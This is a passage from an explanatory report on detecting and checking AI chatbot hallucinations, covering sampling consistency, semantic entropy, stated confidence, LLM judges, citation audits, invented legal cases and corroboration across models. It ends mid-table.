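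Users can do a rough version of this by asking the question in another language, or by asking a chatbot from a developer in another country. If the answers differ, the first one needs checking, though the difference doesn't show which is right.

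## Checking an answer without outside sources

When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, they got three different dates. A model that has learned a date well usually gives the same one every time. If it hasn't, many dates are about equally probable, and each attempt can produce a different one. A reader can therefore test an answer by asking again and seeing whether the details change. Each attempt should be in a new conversation, because the model may repeat an earlier answer that is still in its input.

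A user can also look for errors by asking the model how confident it is or having it question its own draft. A developer can examine the model's internal activity, and a second model can evaluate the answer.

### Measuring how much answers vary

"Paris" and "It's Paris" differ in wording but not in meaning, so comparing the words alone would exaggerate the model's uncertainty. Semantic entropy, the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compares meanings:

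1. Software puts the same question to the model several times, typically ten.
2. A language model compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question.
3. The software works out the share of answers in each group and calculates the entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*, and ln is the natural logarithm. Another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but simple counts work about as well and need only the text of the answers.

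Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times when a little-known bridge opened. Seven answers give 1931, two give 1934 and one gives 1928. Then *H* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. *H* would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. The operator can choose a cut-off above which the chatbot warns the user or declines to answer.

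A wrong answer can score 0. If the model has learned a wrong date and gives it all ten times, *H* is 0, just as it would be for the right date. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that for about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on a standard set of questions, all ten answers were identical. The paper's remedy is to train models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, but this wouldn't help with a falsehood the model has learned well. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) concludes that detection methods detect consistency rather than correctness.

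Correct answers can also vary. When asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, Llama 2 sometimes gave 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The software put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

### How well it works, and what it costs

Researchers usually score these methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. In the original 2024 tests, which used models that are now old, such as Llama 2, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. A version that ignored meaning scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70.

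Later results are less consistent. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found that semantic entropy was the best single method on two sets of factual questions but scored only 0.70 on a set of medical questions. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.60 alone, while a combination of 31 signals that included it reached 0.82 in its best run.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 methods on 17 sets of tasks, mainly with four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Averaging their results across the four models gives these AUROC scores for some of the methods:

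| Method | What it uses | Answers to questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning across five answers | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Contradictions between the answer and five others | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model rated the words it wrote | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Self-evaluation | The probability the model gives to "false" when asked about its answer | 0.73 | 0.61 |
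| MIND | Internal activity, without labelled examples | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| SAPLMA | Internal activity, with labelled examples | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Of these methods, semantic entropy did worst on questions. This may be partly because several of Li and colleagues' question sets included a passage or a list of options, whereas the 2024 researchers removed the passages to make the questions harder. Li and colleagues also took five samples per question instead of ten.

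Summaries were harder to check with every method in the table. A summary contains many claims, and the model can select and word them differently each time without making an error. A single score for the whole summary doesn't show the reader which name or number might be wrong.

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Grouping them can take another 45 comparisons, each in both directions, if no two answers agree. A small classifier can reduce this work by predicting semantic entropy from the model's internal activity during a single answer. On the medical questions it scored 0.61, compared with 0.70 for the full method, but in Li and colleagues' comparison it averaged 0.71 on questions, compared with 0.62 for the full method.

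The simplest version needs only two answers, as in Kalai and colleagues' test, where models abstained if their answers disagreed.

### How sure the model says it is

Asking a chatbot for its confidence takes one extra line in the prompt. The number can be useful even if it is badly calibrated. Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and its stated confidence is 98% for every right answer and 96% for every wrong one. Those figures are far too high overall, but a cutoff of 97% would separate all the right answers from the wrong ones.

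ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They scored the stated confidence with the Brier score:

*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*p<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*)²

Here *n* is the number of questions, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the stated confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right answer contributes 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one contributes 0.81.

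Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would score about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it.

The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration. For example, a random guesser can be perfectly calibrated but still score worse than a slightly overconfident model that knows most of the answers.

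A narrower measure is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. On a set of proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a gap of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and 0.27 for Gemini 3. GPT-5.2's gap was below 0.01 when it gave its highest confidence rating, so that rating was trustworthy on those tasks. Most of the other models were overconfident when they gave their highest rating.

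Chatbots that state the same confidence can differ in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a quiz about charts with only 34 underlying questions. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98% and got 97% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stated 98% but got only 84% right, while Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89% and getting 97% right. In a harder test, where models had to find answers in folders of financial documents, Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

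A model's stated confidence can be somewhat informative even on problems that nobody has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. They excluded 13 after an audit, and the model attempted the other 87. Its estimates ranked successes above failures better than chance would (AUROC 0.71). The model made these estimates before attempting the problems, which may be harder than rating a finished answer.

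### Questions about its own draft

In a method called chain-of-verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft's claims, answers them and corrects the draft. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* lists it as a way to reduce hallucinations in medicine. If a draft biography credits a chemist with a prize in 1962, the model might write the question "Who won that prize in 1962?" and answer it with a different name.

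Asking a chatbot separate questions about the facts behind its answer may reveal a mistake. The models that Hu and colleagues tested often chose the wrong scientist even though they correctly answered separate questions about the facts that determined the right choice. A separate question may avoid the association that misled the model the first time.

Jung and Gonen's results suggest that asking "Does this syndrome exist?" is a better check than asking "What is this syndrome?" The model should also answer without the draft in its input, since it could otherwise copy an error from it.

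The researchers who developed semantic entropy tested a related method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with little information about them online. Software split the biographies into 150 claims and produced questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the software measured how much the answers varied. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The result supports asking fresh questions, though it doesn't show how well a model corrects its own draft.

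### Signals inside the model

If a model gives several names or dates about the same probability of coming next, the one that appears in the answer may be invented, and software could highlight it.

Checking a model's uncertainty works better for the first invention in an answer than for later ones. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured uncertainty token by token in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Uncertainty rose sharply at the first unsupported claim, then fell by half within one token. By then the invented detail was part of the text, and the model could continue from it with little uncertainty. For instance, once a biography names the wrong university, the model may add a matching department and professor.

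Semantic entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. These follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common as the first ones, so a tool that highlights uncertain words could miss most of the false claims. If the tool flags one detail, a reader has reason to doubt the sentences that build on it too.

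Chakrabarti's title refers to errors building up faster within an answer in larger models, not to larger models making more errors overall. On one test, the share of supported claims rose from 37% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% in the largest.

In Li and colleagues' comparison, classifiers that use a model's internal activity scored highest on questions. One of them, SAPLMA, may have had an advantage because it was trained on labelled answers to the same kinds of questions as those in the test. In the 2024 experiments, a similar classifier did worse when the test questions came from a different set. MIND needs no labelled answers and can run while the model is writing.

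*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that used only a model's internal activity while it processed a question to predict whether its answer would be right. A chatbot could use this signal to decline before writing anything. But such checks require access to a model's internals, which ordinary users of commercial chatbots don't have.

### A second model as judge

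An LLM judge can detect false content fairly well when it has a source to compare it with, as Fox and colleagues' judges did with transcripts of consultations. Without a source, it has to rely on what it learned in training and on whether the answer is internally consistent.

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models as judges of fabricated details in computer code. Three OpenAI models altered real code by inventing a method, parameter, variable or package with a plausible name. Three smaller OpenAI models then judged about 100,000 of the altered snippets, each with its surrounding code. The researchers told the judges to reject invented names but didn't tell them that the snippets were false.

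The judges accepted the false code 78% of the time, a figure the paper calls the mean fool rate. All three accepted 57% of the snippets, and all three rejected fewer than 5%. A majority vote would have passed 83% of them. Rejecting a snippet whenever any judge objected would have caught 43%, but it would also have rejected more correct code.

The judges' mistakes overlapped. If the mistakes had been independent, all three judges would have accepted about 47% of the snippets (0.78³), but they accepted 57%. Adding more judges of the same kind would therefore help less than adding judges whose mistakes were independent.

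These judges were small, cheap models, and larger ones might do better. A fool rate also doesn't include how often the same judges accept correct code, so it can't measure how well they tell correct code from incorrect code. Still, the test is a reason not to treat a judge's approval as proof.

### Why invented package names get through

Packages are bundles of ready-made code that programmers download by name from public registries. Invented packages had a fool rate of 0.93, compared with about 0.75 for the other three types of fabrication. A judge can often catch an undefined variable by looking for its definition in the surrounding code. A package is defined outside the file, so the surrounding code may not contradict an invented one.

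Whether a package's name sounds plausible or unfamiliar is weak evidence of whether the package exists. Programmers can use almost any name that nobody has taken, and the judge may not recognize a real package because it is obscure or newer than the judge's training data. Looking the name up in the registry settles whether the package exists.

Models that write code have the same problem. In *Refusing the Impossible*, models went along with 94% of requests to use nonexistent packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry, but accepted only 14% of misspelled names of real packages. Sixteen of the 17 models accepted one invented package, "dotenv-vault-lite", and DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip for it.

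Larger models improved much more on tasks that were impossible in theory than on requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. The five largest hallucinated on 32% of the impossible tasks and 85% of the package requests. A model can use reasoning to find a contradiction in a task, but not to determine which package names people have registered.

The study's own judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was given a note with each request explaining why nobody could fulfil it. Its verdicts matched human labels on 94% of 138 responses, but the researchers had reconsidered any labels that differed from the judge's verdicts, which may have raised the figure. This task was easier than the one Erfanian and colleagues set, because the note identified the false detail.

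A registry check can also miss malicious packages, because attackers can register package names that models tend to invent.

### Errors that look certain

None of these checks works well on a falsehood that the model has learned thoroughly. If most of the training text on a subject repeats a misconception, the model may repeat it in every sample, report high confidence in it and repeat it again when answering questions about its draft. A judge model trained on similar text may accept it too. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) proposes combining the answers of several models, which helps only if they don't share the error.

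An outdated fact can look as certain as a current one. A model with older training data could give the former £7,500 threshold for British political donations in all ten samples, because that figure was correct in the text it learned from.

A model may also repeat a falsehood because of something in its input, such as a planted web page, a biased system prompt or the user's opinion. Repeating the question with the same input can then produce answers that agree but are wrong. Users can leave out their opinion and turn off web search before asking again, but they usually can't remove the system prompt, and they can't remove propaganda the model learned in training.

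## Checking claims and citations against sources

A chatbot may give the same outdated figure every time someone asks, but looking up the current figure will expose the error. Checking outside sources can reveal confident mistakes that don't show up in a model's own signals, as long as the checker finds the right source and reads it correctly.

### One claim at a time

Long answers often mix true and false statements, so the standard procedure checks each one separately. Suppose a chatbot writes this about Marie Curie: "She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. Pierre died in 1906, so she won her second prize alone in 1911." The checker then does the following:

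1. Split the answer into atomic claims. The first sentence contains at least two, that Curie shared the prize with Pierre and that she shared it with Becquerel.
2. Reword each claim so that it makes sense alone. "She won her second prize in 1911" becomes "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911".
3. Search for evidence, either on the web or in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it unproven.
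5. Turn the verdicts into a score.

Language models usually perform most of these steps, and any step can go wrong. Splitting a sentence into separate claims can hide a doubtful statement. Curie's husband did die in 1906, and she did win a prize alone in 1911, so both claims pass. But splitting the sentence removes the word "so", which suggested that Pierre would have shared the second prize if he had lived. Rewording a claim can also create an error. If the software expands "her second prize" to "her second Nobel Prize in Physics", it will mark the answer down for an error the answer didn't contain, because the 1911 prize was for chemistry.

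A search can miss the right page. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that his software had classed as invented, and eight turned out to be real. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), researchers checked 464 suspect references in computing education papers by hand and classed only 30 as hallucinated. They were deliberately cautious, so some of the others may also be invented. A claim is therefore unproven, but not necessarily false, when a search fails to find its source.

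If the search returns a weak source, such as a propaganda site, the checker may mark a false claim as supported. The verdict can also be wrong when the source is good. People don't always agree on whether a passage supports a claim, for instance when the page gives "about 40" and the answer gives "40". *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which ambiguous cases like these substantially changed the ranking of automatic checkers.

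Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked ten scientists to assess a chatbot's answers about the scientists' own papers. The scientists readily noticed wrong and incomplete answers but overlooked some subtle fabrications and citation errors, which a written list of 20 error types seemed to help them find.

### Scoring the verdicts

FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. They developed it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the evidence. An answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.8. But an answer consisting only of "Marie Curie was a scientist" scores 1, so a chatbot can score well by writing very little.

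SAFE, which Wei, Yang and colleagues presented in 2024, uses web search for evidence and also gives credit for length. The evaluator first chooses a target *K*, the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. Then

*P* = supported / checked

*R* = min(supported / *K*, 1)

score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* stands for precision and *R* for recall. The last line is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low. With *K* = 40, three answers about Curie might score as follows:

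| Answer | Claims checked | Supported | *P* | *R* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Medium length | 20 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| Long and careless | 60 | 36 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The careless answer scores higher, although 24 of its claims lack support, compared with four in the medium answer. With *K* set to 16, the medium answer would have scored higher, by 0.89 to 0.75. Such a score therefore means little unless the evaluator reports *K*.

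Recall usually means the share of the needed facts that an answer contains. SAFE has no list of needed facts, so its recall is only a count of supported claims. Sixteen true statements about Curie's childhood would get the same *R* as sixteen about her research, and the score would not show that the answer had left out radium. To find a particular gap, a checker needs a list of what belongs in the answer, like the ones Fox and colleagues made for medical notes.

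Many chatbots now cite web pages, and the newest checking systems test those citations instead of searching for separate evidence. In 2024, language models identified the paper that a scientific sentence should cite only 4% to 18% of the time on the CiteME test. Onweller and colleagues report that CiteGuard, a 2025 system that searches before deciding, reached 68%. Their own 2026 system follows each link in a long report and compares the linked page with the sentence that cites it.

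### What web search changes

A model without retrieval has to reconstruct a reference from what it learned in training, while a model with retrieval can copy the title, authors and figures if they are in its input. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) compared literature reviews by three AI systems from mid-2025. ChatGPT Deep Research, which searches and reads many pages before writing, invented none of its references and got every detail right in 78% of them. Across all three systems, only 33% of the references were free of errors. Most of the others were real papers with wrong details, and 3% were invented.

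Retrieval doesn't help if the search finds a poor page, which was the main problem in Stanford HAI's news test. The model can also misread a good page. This was rare in the news test, but those questions had short answers. Legal questions are harder because the model may have to work out what a court decided and whether the decision still applies. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that used retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

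Some systems write a claim and then look for a source. In that case, the linked page played no part in the answer, and it may cover the claim's topic without supporting the claim. Readers usually can't tell from the link whether the system found the page before or after writing the claim.

### Sources that do not exist

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, does not support the claim, or supports the claim but is unreliable. The first failure is the easiest to measure.

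Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers. They asked 26 models, without web search, to supply the missing reference with its authors, journal, year and an identifying number. Software looked for each title in four large indexes of research. The title was missing from all four indexes in 55% of the responses, and in 35% of the responses from the five models released in 2026.

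Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often, in 10% of its responses, but it declined to give a reference in 52%. When it did give one, it had invented it 21% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 most often got every detail right (55%), followed by GPT-5.5 (48%). When a model identified a real paper, it nearly always got the journal and year right, but it got the full author list right only about half the time. Typically, the first author was correct and the model had made up the rest.

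The test was probably harder than ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the researchers removed was made up, so there may have been no real paper that fitted the gap.

In a study that the press covered in November 2025, Linardon and colleagues at Deakin University in Australia had an older ChatGPT model write six literature reviews on mental health. Of the 176 references, 35 (20%) were invented, 64 were real papers with errors in the details, and 77 were entirely correct. The headline of Mallett's article for Tech.co (2025) overstates this by saying that ChatGPT fabricates references more than half the time. According to Naser, the model was GPT-4o, and it invented 6% of its references on depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders. This fits the theory that models make more errors about facts that appear rarely in their training text.

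Nearly all the invented references had a DOI, a permanent code that leads to a paper online. Of these codes, 64% led to real papers on unrelated subjects. So a reader has to check that the title and authors on the page match the reference, not just that the link works.

Chatbots with web search can invent web addresses too. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems, most of them now old. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not open. Between 3% and 13% of all links neither opened nor had a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, which suggests that those pages never existed. The archive is incomplete, so a few may have been real. For four OpenAI models, none of the dead links had an archived copy, as one would expect if the models were making up addresses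 instead of copying them from search results.

Dead links are easy to fix with a small program that tests links. When Rao and colleagues gave one to three newer models, the share of dead links in GPT-5.1's answers fell from 16% to 0.6%, and the other two models also ended below 1%. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because sites blocked it. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same check but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

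Comparing several models' references is a rougher check. Naser asked ten models for references on the same subjects, and works that at least three of them cited were real 95.6% of the time. The method helps mainly with well-known papers, since several models are less likely to cite the same obscure one.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC had 14 models with web search write research reports, then used software to pair each sentence with the pages it cited. An LLM judge assessed whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

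For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the sentences that cited them. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 48%. A reader who checks only that a link opens a page on the right subject will miss most of these failures.

The researchers also varied how many times two models could use their tools, for example to run a search. More searching went with less support:

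| Tool uses allowed | Sentences supported, GPT-5.4 | Sentences supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues think the models get worse at matching facts to pages as the number of pages grows. Some of the decline may come from their method, which compares a sentence with one page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines facts from two pages can fail against both. The method also treats a link at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, though the model may have added it for only some of them. Longer research probably produces more sentences of both kinds. The judge also failed a sentence if the page didn't mention the fact or if the result was uncertain, so these figures are not rates of false statements.

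The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) describes a simpler audit, in which Haus Research looked only for numbers. Haus checked 1,826 citations that the search chatbot Perplexity gave for claims about technology companies. In 35% of cases, the page either didn't open or contained none of the figures in the claim. Haus is little known and the article is a secondhand account, but the result is in line with the PwC study.

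Readers can do the same check by searching the cited page for the number, name or date. If it is there, they still need to read the sentences around it, because a figure for one year or country may appear in the answer as a general fact.

### Sources that are unreliable

A citation can be accurate even when the cited page is unreliable, such as an April Fools' article about microscopic bees. Claim-by-claim checking makes this problem worse if the checker accepts whatever the page contains.

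No good overall rate exists for this fault, because someone has to judge the quality of each source, and the evidence comes from particular subjects. In the Demos test of Russian narratives, all five models cited a sanctioned propaganda outlet favourably. The AI Downside also describes an audit by Trellner Research, another little-known firm, which traced 215,128 machine-made "best software" pages to three linked websites. Those sites had become the third-largest source of evidence for Perplexity's product recommendations. A reader who opened one of the pages would have found the recommendation just as Perplexity had reported it. It helps to ask who published the page, what they gain from it, where they got their information, and whether other sources reached the same conclusion independently.

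### Invented references in published research

Authors sometimes copy references from a chatbot without looking them up. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Formatting errors and gaps in the databases leave some real references unmatched, so the researchers measured how much the share of unmatched references had risen from its level before ChatGPT.

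By August 2025, the increase in invented references was between 0.2% and 0.4% of all references in three of the four collections studied, and 1.9% in the fourth, which holds working papers in social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few, mixed in with real ones, which makes them hard to notice.

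Zhao and colleagues estimate that moderators at one large preprint server missed 79% of the invented references submitted to it. They also followed biology preprints into journals and found that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

An unmatched title doesn't prove that a chatbot invented it. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) makes this point about a similar audit in *The Lancet*, whose findings could also reflect deliberate manipulation or paper mills, which are businesses that produce fake research. The timing does point to chatbots, though, as does the higher rate of invented references in fields where more of the writing showed signs of AI use. *Testing Our Foundations* also found an increase at a leading computing education conference, from three confirmed invented references in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

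### Invented cases in court

In 2023, two lawyers in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, penalised both lawyers. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of rulings like this one, lists ten invented cases for *Mata v. Avianca*.

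The database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where nobody confirmed the use of AI. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Judges and prosecutors have made the same mistake. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and vacated a trial court's order in a case involving invented and misrepresented authorities.

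The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. Recent totals may still rise, because he keeps finding older decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the count at 712 in late December 2025, but the current figures imply about 940 cases from before 2026. The database can't include inventions that no one noticed.

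Looking up a legal citation is now quick and free. CourtListener, a site run by the non-profit Free Law Project, matches citations against more than 18 million in its records. Hicks, who writes for the project, points out that the lookup shows only whether a case exists. Someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument, and lawyers need a separate service, a citator, to find out whether a later court has overturned it.

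A dispute in Delaware, *Leiske v. Kidd*, shows that fabricated material can remain after a first correction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained made-up quotations. The lawyer responsible admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version the next day. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the wrong descriptions of the cases, and the defendants had to write to the court again.

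Several American courts have responded with rules on verification:

- In Florida, a lawyer's signature on a filing now counts as a statement that the lawyer has verified the legal authorities in it, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics Watch*. The authorities must exist and the citations must be accurate.
- Connecticut requires lawyers and people representing themselves to verify all citations, authorities and evidence that AI produces. Those who don't can lose the case as a penalty (Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports the rule).
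- The federal appeals court in Denver, the 10th Circuit, posted a rule in November 2026 under which filers must certify that a person has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027 it can strike out a document, dismiss an appeal or impose a fine, as Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports.

These rules make a named person responsible for the check, but they work only if that person reads the cases. The corrected Delaware brief no longer contained false quotations, and a lawyer who confirmed only that each case existed could have certified it in good faith.

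## Corroboration by independent sources

A cited page can match an answer exactly and still be wrong, so it makes sense to look for corroboration, which is support for a claim from sources that did not get it from one another. A second source adds weight only if it could have contradicted the first. Suppose a local newspaper reports that a bridge will close next week, and another paper reprints the story. The reprint would have appeared even if the first reporter had misunderstood the council. If the second paper had called the council itself, it might have caught the mistake.

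### How much a second source adds

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives the size of the effect:

new odds = old odds × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a 50% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 1. The two P terms are the probabilities that a source would report the claim if it were true and if it were false.

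Suppose there is a 50% chance that the closure is real, and each paper reports a closure 90% of the time when it is real and 20% of the time when it is not. One report then multiplies the odds that the closure is real by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5.

| Reports of the closure | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| Two, from papers that each made their own enquiries | 20.25 to 1 | 95% |
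| Two, but the second paper copied the first | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |

When one newspaper reprints another's story without checking it, the copy doesn't change the odds that the story is true, because the paper would have reprinted it either way. The same applies to a hundred copies on a network of propaganda sites.

The starting probability matters too. If the closure was only 1% likely before any reports, two independent reports would raise that to just 17%.

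### Asking a second chatbot

Chatbots from different companies don't usually copy each other's answers, but they are trained on much of the same text and may find the same web pages. A second chatbot's agreement is therefore stronger evidence than a copy of the first answer, but weaker evidence than agreement from an independent source.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

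shared error = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. When one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both would accept the same 0.5% if their errors were independent, and the same 5% if the second model erred only where the first did.

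The researchers tested 15 open models on true and false statements, and the errors in their text answers had a correlation of about 0.25. If two chatbots were as reliable as the newspapers and their errors were correlated to this degree, both would accept a false claim 8% of the time, twice as often as two independent sources would. If their correct answers were correlated to the same degree, both would accept a true claim about 83% of the time. Their agreement would then multiply the odds that a claim is true by 0.83/0.08, or about 10, and raise its probability from 50% to 91%, compared with 82% for one chatbot and 95% for two independent sources.

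Choosing a second chatbot from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues also judged the statements with classifiers based on the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the shared error rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the shared error rate rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate second model would probably help more than choosing one just because it comes from a different family.

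Users can also ask about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations, for example whether a bridge is older than the station and whether it is newer. A chatbot that answers "yes" to both has made at least one mistake. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their text answers. The rest were consistent mistakes, which this check can't catch.

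### Why models make the same mistakes

When two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company tended to agree more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

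*HalluScore* seems to find the opposite, that stronger models such as GPT-5 overlap less with others. It measures how often two models hallucinate on the same questions, so a model that makes few errors has few that can overlap with another model's. Both results can be true if strong models make fewer mistakes but tend to make the same ones as other strong models. Overlap within model families was high in this test too, at 62% for two Claude models and 66% for two DeepSeek models.

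Gaps in the training text are one likely reason that different models make the same errors. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined invented names in code for the programming language Rust. It found that 55% of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. The paper suggests that the models mixed things up in similar ways because they lacked the same information.

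*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found signs that GPT and Claude models share some of the errors they make consistently. For the two smaller Claude models tested, the overlap was greater than chance would explain.

### Panels and debates

Some developers have several models vote on an answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel contains:

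effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above 2.6.

Nine models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. Answers counted as right if they matched the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed with one another, so some of the "errors" are matters of interpretation.

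In a debate, models read one another's answers and may revise their own. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested debate with 23 fairly small open models. It beat a single answer on three of four automatically scored tasks, but a simple vote over nine separate answers from the same model did about as well or better with less than a third of the tokens.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to panels. One model wrote 12 answers to each problem, and a panel of different models then chose among them. On all seven benchmarks, this worked better than taking the most common of the 12 answers.

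| Method | Compared with | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
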